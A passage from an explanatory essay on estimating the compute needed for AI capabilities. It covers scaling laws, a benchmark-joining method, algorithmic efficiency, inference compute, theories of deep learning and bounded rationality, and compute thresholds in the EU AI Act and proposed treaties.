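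They treat the result as an upper limit, since a model could do good science without imitating every habit of human writers. They also allow for people being worse judges than the ideal one. The answer depends heavily on that allowance and on the constants in the scaling law. With the compute divided optimally between model size and data, the 10,000-token paper requires the following:

| Judge | With Hoffmann's constants | With Epoch AI's corrected constants |
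|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 3 × 10^41 FLOP | 9 × 10^37 FLOP |
| Needs 100 times as much text | 3 × 10^28 FLOP | 6 × 10^26 FLOP |

These estimates span almost 15 orders of magnitude, nearly as many as Cotra's biological anchors. The highest requires extending the law to about 6 × 10^14 times the compute of the largest known training run. We also can't use this approach to estimate how much compute superhuman ability needs, because a perfect imitation of human text would be only as good as the people who wrote it.

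### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Another option is to skip loss and measure ability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. But a benchmark stops being useful when the best models answer nearly everything correctly, and newer models often take different tests from older ones. Anson Ho, who had earlier estimated the limits of CMOS chips, and other researchers addressed this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

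score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d))),

where c is the model's capability, d the benchmark's difficulty and s how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores.

Suppose s is 1, an easy test has a difficulty of 0, and a hard test has a difficulty of 4. A model that scores 88 percent on the easy test and 12 percent on the hard one has a capability of 2. A newer model that has taken only the hard test and scored 50 percent has a capability of 4. We can compare the two models and predict that the newer one would score 98 percent on the easy test.

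This provides the common scale that claims about diminishing returns need. Equal steps on it represent equal changes in the odds of answering test questions correctly, which are not necessarily equal gains in intelligence. The scale also can't show how models would do on work unlike any benchmark. Genewein and colleagues still consider it a sounder basis for extrapolation than individual tests.

### A wall declared in 2025

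Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, used a single benchmark, MMLU-Pro, to argue that larger models were close to a limit. The benchmark contains multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Shukla drew an S-shaped curve through the scores of two models and used Hoffmann's exponent to relate the scores to training compute. On this curve, a score of 90 percent, which he takes as a rough sign of AGI, requires about 10^25 FLOP. The curve levels off near 95 percent, and each further tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two percentage points. He concluded that the best models had reached about 90 percent of the highest possible performance on general benchmarks and that the next generation would be only marginally better.

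The results of 2026 contradict that forecast. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the equations of fluid flow, the conversion of 500,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. The time horizons that METR measures also kept growing throughout the year. One would not have expected these results from models a few percentage points better at Shukla's test.

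Shukla's curve may still be right about MMLU-Pro. No score can exceed 100 percent, so progress on any such test has to slow as models approach the top. A rise from 90 to 95 percent halves the number of errors, and on the joined scale it is the same gain in capability as a rise from 50 to 68 percent. Shukla estimates that the first rise takes 5.6 times the compute. At Genewein and colleagues' rate, effective compute grows that much in about nine months.

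Shukla's argument was only about scaling. He expected progress to come from better training after the prediction stage and from letting models compute for longer before answering, and much of it did. His mistake was to treat the maximum score on one test as a limit on what the next models could do.

### How fast better methods reduce the compute needed

The threefold annual improvement that Genewein and colleagues use for image recognition is at the low end of current estimates. For language models, they cite similar or possibly higher rates, and about sixfold per year from the joined benchmarks. If a model takes 10^27 FLOP to train today, matching it in five years would take 4 × 10^24 FLOP at the threefold rate and 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP at the sixfold rate. Cotra's lifetime anchor falls between these two figures.

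Hippke estimated that chess improved more slowly, with modern software bringing a gain of two to three orders of magnitude over about ten years, or a factor of 1.6 to 2 per year. Home computers running the software of their day reached Kasparov's level around 2006.

A single rate may also mislead, because some methods help large models much more than small ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier study had put the total gain for language models between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the main improvements one at a time from small models, the effects multiplied together to less than 10-fold. Other improvements from the literature added less than another factor of 10. They attributed most of the remaining gain to the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, whose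 advantage grows with the amount of compute.

A small difference in exponents can produce this. Suppose the reducible part of the loss falls as C^(−0.10) with an old method and as C^(−0.12) with a new one, where C is compute relative to a point at which the methods are equally good. To match the new method at C, the old one needs C^1.2. At C = 10^5 the new method needs 10 times less compute than the old one, and at C = 10^10 it needs 100 times less, with no further change to the algorithm. Effective compute doesn't capture this dependence, because it treats the gain from algorithms as the same at every scale. A developer with only small computers would have seen much less progress than the headline rates suggest.

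### Using more compute at inference

Developers can also improve results by using more compute when they run a model. For example, Braun's chess network has a rating of about 1,660 without search. The same network reaches 2,460 with 100 searches per move, 2,930 with 1,000, and 3,250 with 100,000.

Braun also tested whether a smaller network could make up for its weakness by searching more. He trained one 13 times smaller to imitate a larger one. With the same number of searches, it was 291 points weaker. It caught up when it made 850 searches to the larger network's 64, which takes about the same amount of arithmetic. But in the time the larger network needs for 64 searches, the smaller one made only 186, because each search also involves work outside the network, and it was still 166 points weaker. Two programs with equal FLOP can therefore take very different amounts of time.

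Language models can use extra compute to write longer chains of reasoning or to try a problem many times. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one correct answer, and 500 give more than 99 percent. The extra attempts help only if something can recognize the correct answer. A proof checker can do this in mathematics, but no program can reliably pick out the best of 500 business plans.

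In 2022 Boaz Barak estimated how much inference a model would need to replace a person at a desk job. He allowed for unspoken thoughts and for choosing among several attempts, and arrived at 10^5 to 10^6 tokens per hour. A model with 10 trillion parameters uses about 2 × 10^13 FLOP per token, so that rate would take 6 × 10^14 to 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's central figure for the brain is in this range, but both the model's size and the number of tokens were guesses.

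The price of inference has fallen faster than the compute it needs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better methods reduce inference compute by a factor of about three per year for models whose parameters anyone can download. They cite studies in which the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 13 per year. Part of that drop comes from better hardware and competition among sellers, so we can't infer from prices how far the compute requirement has fallen.

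### The training runs of 2026

The leading developers haven't published how much compute they used for their 2026 models, but we can estimate it. Genewein and colleagues report that the largest training runs have grown about fourfold per year. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, that trend gives about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by late 2026. As a rough upper limit, a one-gigawatt data centre of Rubin chips running at 20 percent of its peak 8-bit speed for 90 days would perform about 10^28 FLOP.

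An amount in this range is therefore enough to train a model that can complete a week's software work in about half of its attempts and help solve open problems in mathematics. It excludes the compute that developers use for research and inference.

In 2022, Boaz Barak guessed that a system able to replace many office workers might need 10 to 100 trillion parameters, and he expected that it would take new ideas as well as scale. With 20 training tokens per parameter, as in Chinchilla, training a model of that size would take between 10^28 and 10^30 FLOP. The 2026 models are at or below the bottom of this range. They don't yet do everything an office worker does, so we can't conclude that his range was too high, but they do some work that he considered harder to automate than passing tests.

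Inference for a single result can take a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. The Claude model that found a faster algorithm for 3-SAT wrote 14 million tokens. If it used a trillion parameters for each token, writing them took about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, which one Rubin chip at peak speed could perform in half an hour. If training took 3 × 10^27 FLOP, it used 100 million times as much compute.

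## What a theory linking compute to intelligence would have to state

Measuring working programs is one of eight ways researchers have tried to link an amount of computing to a level of intelligence. The table compares an example of each.

| Attempt | Starts from | Derives | Kind of result | What connects it to intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's one-kilogram computer | Energy, volume and constants of nature | 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second | Ceiling | Nothing, so it needs a separate figure for the task |
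| Forethought's limit for chips | Landauer's principle and 10 erasures per FLOP | 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule | Ceiling for irreversible chips | A guess that software could improve by 12 orders of magnitude |
| Carlsmith's and Cotra's brain estimates | Counts of neurons, synapses and spikes | 10^15 FLOP/s to run a mind, 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP to train one | Sufficient budgets, if the estimates are right | A program can replace each spike with a few FLOP and learn in one of the assumed ways |
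| Stiefel and Coggan's energy equation | The power a detailed brain simulation used | 7.8 × 10^22 watts | Claimed minimum | Thinking takes as much computing as simulating cells |
| Perrier's watts per intelligence | Landauer's principle and a list of tasks | A floor in watts per point | Minimum with an unknown constant | The score per erased bit can't exceed α |
| Hutter's AIXItl | All programs of up to l bits, with t steps each | About t × 2^l steps per turn | Sufficient budget | A program with the ability is short and has a short proof |
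| The Ingenia Theorem | The NP-hardness of a learning problem | No fast method can learn human-like behaviour | Claimed minimum, as a growth rate | Human behaviour is as hard to learn as any data a program can generate |
| Chess and language-model measurements | Programs that work | 3 × 10^8 instructions per move for Kasparov's level | Sufficient budget | A rating or a prediction error stands for wider ability |

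Only three of the eight aim at a minimum, and in all three the weak point is in the last column. To replace the assumptions in that column, a theory would have to specify:

1. the tasks and how to score them;
2. the resources it counts;
3. how much of each resource goes to training and how much to use;
4. what the program knows at the start without paying for it;
5. which programs it covers;
6. whether it covers typical inputs or only the worst ones;
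7. a measurement that could prove it wrong.

### The task and the score

A score needs a scale as well as a set of tasks, and the choice of scale can decide the answer. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, asked whether AI that improves itself could become infinitely capable in a finite time. For each test, they take the logarithm of L/L*, where L is the system's error and L* is the lowest achievable error. They use a weighted average of these logarithms to measure how far the system is from the best possible performance, and define capability as how much this distance has shrunk since a reference date.

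On that scale, capability has a maximum. If the error was 40 percent at the reference date and the lowest possible error is 2 percent, the score can rise by at most ln 20, or about 3. No amount of computing can make it infinite, so only Jafari and colleagues' second definition of runaway progress could apply here, in which the rate of improvement becomes infinite at a finite score.

### Operations and other resources

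A computation can require a minimum amount of data movement as well as arithmetic. Jia-Wei Hong and H. T. Kung proved in 1981 that a computer multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the schoolbook method has to move at least about n^3/√M numbers in and out of its fast memory, where M is how many numbers that memory holds. If n is 10,000 and M is a million, the minimum is roughly a billion numbers. Making the fast memory four times as large would halve this minimum without changing the amount of arithmetic.

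Training also takes a certain number of steps in sequence. A network learns from batches of examples and adjusts its parameters after each batch, so larger batches mean fewer steps. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, discuss a simple model of the cost, which dates from 2018:

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1.

S is the number of steps and E is the number of examples the network processes. S_min is the fewest steps that could work with unlimited examples, and E_min is the fewest examples that could work with unlimited steps. A developer who accepts twice the minimum number of steps needs twice the minimum number of examples. Getting within 10 percent of the minimum number of steps takes 11 times the minimum number of examples. The compute needed for training therefore depends on how long the developer is willing to wait.

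### Training, use and free knowledge

Suppose model A takes 10^26 FLOP to train and 10^15 FLOP to answer each question, while model B takes 10^25 FLOP to train and 4 × 10^15 FLOP to answer each question. Model B uses less compute in total for fewer than 30 billion questions, and model A uses less for more than that. A theory that gives a single figure for total compute would therefore have to assume a number of questions.

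Knowledge that a program is given, and so doesn't have to compute, makes a much larger difference. Cotra's lowest and highest estimates for training are 17 orders of magnitude apart, mainly because the lowest takes the results of evolution as given and the highest counts the compute for the whole evolutionary search. Language models are also given the results of human thought, in the form of text. Suppose people wrote Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens at one token per second, and each writer's brain performed the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s. The writing then took 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, over 2,000 times as much as training the model. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that a program without access to human text might need far more compute to learn the same things.

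Earlier training can also change the best way to use additional compute. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) examines networks that classify jets of particles in simulated collisions. For networks trained from scratch, the best split of extra compute was about even between a larger network and more data, but for networks already trained on related collisions, it strongly favoured more data.

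### Which programs and which inputs

Hong and Kung's minimum applies only to the schoolbook method. In 1969, Volker Strassen had already found a different method that needs about a sixth as many multiplications for n = 10,000. A theory that covers only one class of programs can still be useful, but it has to state which class it covers, or people will read it as a limit on every program.

A claim about all programs is harder to make, and may be impossible for tasks of unlimited size. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, another is far faster on all but a finite number of inputs. A fixed, finite task does have a minimum number of operations, although finding it may be hopeless in practice.

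The simplex method shows that the worst inputs can be a misleading guide to how long an algorithm usually takes. George Dantzig invented it in 1947 for planning problems, such as choosing the cheapest way to supply many shops from several warehouses. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems with n variables on which it takes 2^n − 1 steps, or about 10^15 steps for 50 variables. On problems that arose in practice, the number of steps usually grew only in proportion to the size of the problem. In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng offered an explanation by proving that small random changes to the numbers in any such problem make the expected running time polynomial.

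A theory of typical inputs could also show that some abilities are out of reach. Genewein and colleagues think a useful result of this kind would have to identify problems that are hard to solve even approximately. They also think theorists currently know much less about such problems than about worst-case limits.

### A prediction that could fail

Hoffmann and colleagues made such a prediction in 2022. Their measurements implied that Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, was too large for the amount of text it had trained on. They predicted that a model a quarter of the size would do better with the same compute if it trained on more than four times as much text. They trained that model, Chinchilla, and it did better. A test like this couldn't refute Perrier's minimum, because anyone can raise α to fit a program that beats it.

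### Theories of deep learning

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of how neural networks learn, which they call "learning mechanics", is already emerging. They want it to start from first principles, make numerical predictions about average behaviour, and have clearly stated limits on where it applies.

One good example concerns the size of training steps. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, the loss is about ½λx^2, where x is the distance from the lowest point. A training step of size η changes x to (1 − ηλ)x. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the lowest point and lands farther from it than before. In experiments that use all the data at every step, the largest curvature rises to about 2/η and then stays there, although we might expect training to fail at that point. Researchers have since worked out why, and can predict the path of the parameters closely.

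Another result is that the best settings hardly change as a network gets wider if developers scale its starting values and step sizes in a particular way. They can then find good settings on a small model and use them on a large one. Neither result gives the compute needed for an ability, but both meet most of the requirements above for the questions they do answer.

To estimate a compute requirement, a theory would above all have to derive the exponents in scaling laws, which determine how fast prediction error falls with scale. Simon and colleagues say that no theory can yet reliably predict these exponents in advance for realistic networks and data.

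### Deriving an exponent from language

The closest attempt is by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They predict how quickly a language model improves with more text from two measurements of the text itself:

1. The correlation between two tokens that are n positions apart falls as n^(−β).
2. In a sample of P tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about P^(−1/2). The model can detect a correlation only if it is larger than the noise, so it can use context up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)).
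3. With n tokens of context, the uncertainty about the next token is above its lowest possible value by an amount that falls as n^(−γ).
4. Putting the distance from step 2 into step 3 gives a loss that approaches its minimum as P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI, they measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the exponent is 0.141. With these exponents, halving the reducible part of the loss would take about 42 times as much text for the stories and about 136 times as much for Wikipedia. Small language models they trained from scratch improved at close to the predicted rates.

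This theory has a stated task, a measurable input and a prediction that could have failed, but it also has limits. It assumes that the model quickly learns to use whatever context it can detect, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect of some deep networks but not of shallow ones. They had to use trained networks to measure γ, though different designs gave similar values. Their tests covered contexts of only a few tens of tokens, whereas the largest models can use over 100,000. The theory also describes training in which only data is scarce, so it gives an amount of text rather than compute.

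### Are the exponents the same for all data?

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents don't depend on the details of the data. They attribute the loss to three causes. The first is the final step, in which the network converts its outputs into probabilities. As predictions become more confident, the learning signal fades, and the loss from incomplete training falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time. The second is limited width, which forces the network to store features that interfere with one another. The third is limited depth, which gives the network fewer layers over which to average out errors. The losses from these last two causes are inversely proportional to width and depth, respectively.

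The number of parameters grows as the width squared times the depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, a model with eight times as many parameters is twice as wide and twice as deep, so the loss from its limited size halves, which makes the exponent for model size one third. Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and the best use of compute increases both in the same proportion. The reducible loss then falls inversely with the sixth root of compute.

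Liu and Gore's exponent of one third for data is between Hoffmann's 0.28 and Epoch AI's corrected 0.37, but is about twice the values Cagnetta and colleagues derived. Both theories could be right, because Liu and Gore describe large training runs that use each piece of text about once. A direct test would be to train the same large models on several kinds of text and see whether the exponent changes.

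Some evidence suggests that the training method can change the scaling exponent. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a better exponent for compute when the model grows during training. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that even the power-law form may come from the way researchers fit their curves. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) treats the question of when scaling laws break down as open.

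Suppose Liu and Gore are right. The compute needed to reach a given loss is then

C = (c/(L − L_0))^6,

where L_0 is the lowest possible loss and c is a coefficient that depends on the network and the data. Halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute. But lowering c by only 10 percent cuts the compute by 47 percent, and the theory doesn't predict c. Even a complete theory of c would give the compute needed for a certain prediction error, not for an ability.

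### Bounded rationality

An older line of research starts from decisions instead of networks. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed that theories of choice should replace the perfectly rational person with one who has limited knowledge and limited ability to calculate. He called this bounded rationality.

Genewein and colleagues point to a version that Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun published in 2013, with mathematics borrowed from thermodynamics. The agent starts with a default probability p_0(x) for each option x, and deliberation changes it to p(x). The best choice of p maximizes

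Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/p_0(x)),

where U(x) is the value of option x. The second sum measures how far the agent has moved from its defaults, and β is high when moving is cheap. The solution is to make p(x) proportional to p_0(x) e^(βU(x)), so an agent with a low β mostly follows its habits and one with a high β nearly always picks the best option.

For example, suppose a chess player has 32 legal moves, only one of which is good, and at first each seems equally likely to be the good one. Choosing the good move every time takes 5 bits of deliberation. With 3 bits, the best possible agent finds it about three times in four. These figures are the same for every program, even though Deep Blue examined almost 500,000 times as many positions per move as Stockfish 8 needs to play equally well. The theory measures how much the decision changed, not how much computation it took to find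 the good move.

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian came closer to a compute requirement in 1995 with their definition of bounded optimality. An agent is bounded optimal if no other program running on the same machine would do better in the same environment. The compute requirement for a task would then be the smallest machine whose best program reaches the target score. They found provably good programs for simple cases such as a mail-sorting machine with deadlines. No one knows how to find the best program for anything like general intelligence, or how to prove that it is the best.

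### Self-improvement with physical caps

Jafari and colleagues' model of self-improvement contains a test that developers could apply to their own records. If capability I grows at a rate of at least aI^p, and p is greater than 1, it becomes infinite by the time

T = I_0^(1−p)/(a(p − 1)),

where I_0 is the starting capability. With I_0 = 1, a = 0.5 per year and p = 1.5, this is four years. If p is exactly 1, capability doubles every 1.4 years but never becomes infinite.

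But the value of p depends on the scale of measurement. The time horizon that METR measures doubles about every 3.6 months, so its rate of growth is proportional to its size and p is 1. If we count doublings instead, the same measurements show steady growth, and p is 0. Rescaling the errors on individual tests without changing their order can likewise turn steady growth into growth that slows down or speeds up, so Jafari and colleagues can't be right that p stays the same under such a change.

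They also convert a data centre's power, cooling and bandwidth into limits on improvement. Power limits how many bits an irreversible machine can erase per second, but in their model, improvement also depends on algorithmic efficiency, which rises with capability. With compute and data fixed, better algorithms could still accelerate progress unless something limits their efficiency. For a fixed task, that limit is set by the amount of compute the task requires, which the model doesn't provide.

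### Is one law possible?

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that the power of intelligence comes "from our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle". If he was right, knowing how much compute chess needs may not help us estimate how much law or plumbing needs.

Mathematics gives this view some support. Under the no-free-lunch theorem, which Simon and colleagues cite, no learning method can do well on completely arbitrary data, so a law of learning has to depend on the structure of the data. Genewein and colleagues add an argument from compression. A program that is too short to reproduce some data exactly may still reproduce it approximately, but no general method can predict how good the approximation will be without running such programs. Since predicting data is equivalent to compressing it, they conclude that the same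 problem affects any attempt to calculate what an AI could do with limited resources.

Simon and colleagues compare their field to the study of heat, where steam engines came before the theory. Engines had been pumping water out of mines for over a century by 1824, when Sadi Carnot showed that the maximum work from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures the engine runs between. Between 100°C and 20°C, no engine of any design can convert more than about 21 percent of the heat into work. An engineer in 1800 who saw only how much boilers and pistons varied might have doubted that such a rule existed.

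They also point out that neural networks are unusually easy to study, because researchers can record every parameter at every step and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Networks with different designs often learn similar internal representations. Images, sounds and texts also share statistical patterns, which may explain why one training method works on all of them.

The comparison with heat is limited, though, because intelligence has no common output to measure. Carnot's engines all produced work, which anyone could measure by how far they lifted a weight, whereas intelligence scores depend on which tests someone chooses. A law that covers one class of networks on one kind of data looks achievable, and Cagnetta and colleagues may have found part of one. A formula for the minimum compute that intelligence in general requires would first need a measure comparable to work, and no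 one has proposed a convincing one.

### Limits on compute without a theory

EU lawmakers already use training compute to regulate AI, without a theory linking it to intelligence. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. According to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*, its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing one.

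Computing has become more plentiful since the threshold was set in 2023, so it now covers many more models. A 100-megawatt data centre of Rubin chips running at 20 percent of its peak 8-bit speed would pass it in about 20 hours, and Grok 4 exceeded it 50-fold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments. The amendments that took effect in July gave companies more time to meet other parts of the Act but didn't suspend the duties for general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

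Meanwhile, better algorithms have let equally capable models stay below the threshold. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold per year, a developer in 2026 can match a 2023 model trained with 10^25 FLOP by using about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. If it falls sixfold per year, 5 × 10^22 is enough. Raising the threshold would exempt more of the ordinary models that it now covers, but it would also let more capable ones through. Lowering it would do the reverse.

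Some people want to prevent superintelligence altogether by limiting compute. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed a worldwide cap of 10^27 FLOP on training and 10^20 FLOP/s on running a model. That same year, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Training Grok 4 took less compute than Aguirre's cap would allow, but 500 times as much as the treaty would.

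The two caps differ a thousandfold because of different judgements about how much risk to accept, as well as uncertainty about how much compute is dangerous. Neither cap is based on a minimum compute requirement for superintelligence, so neither can guarantee that nobody will build a superintelligence with less compute. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research that would make AI training more efficient. If algorithmic progress makes training three times as efficient each year, a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP could match today's 10^27 FLOP models in a little over six years.
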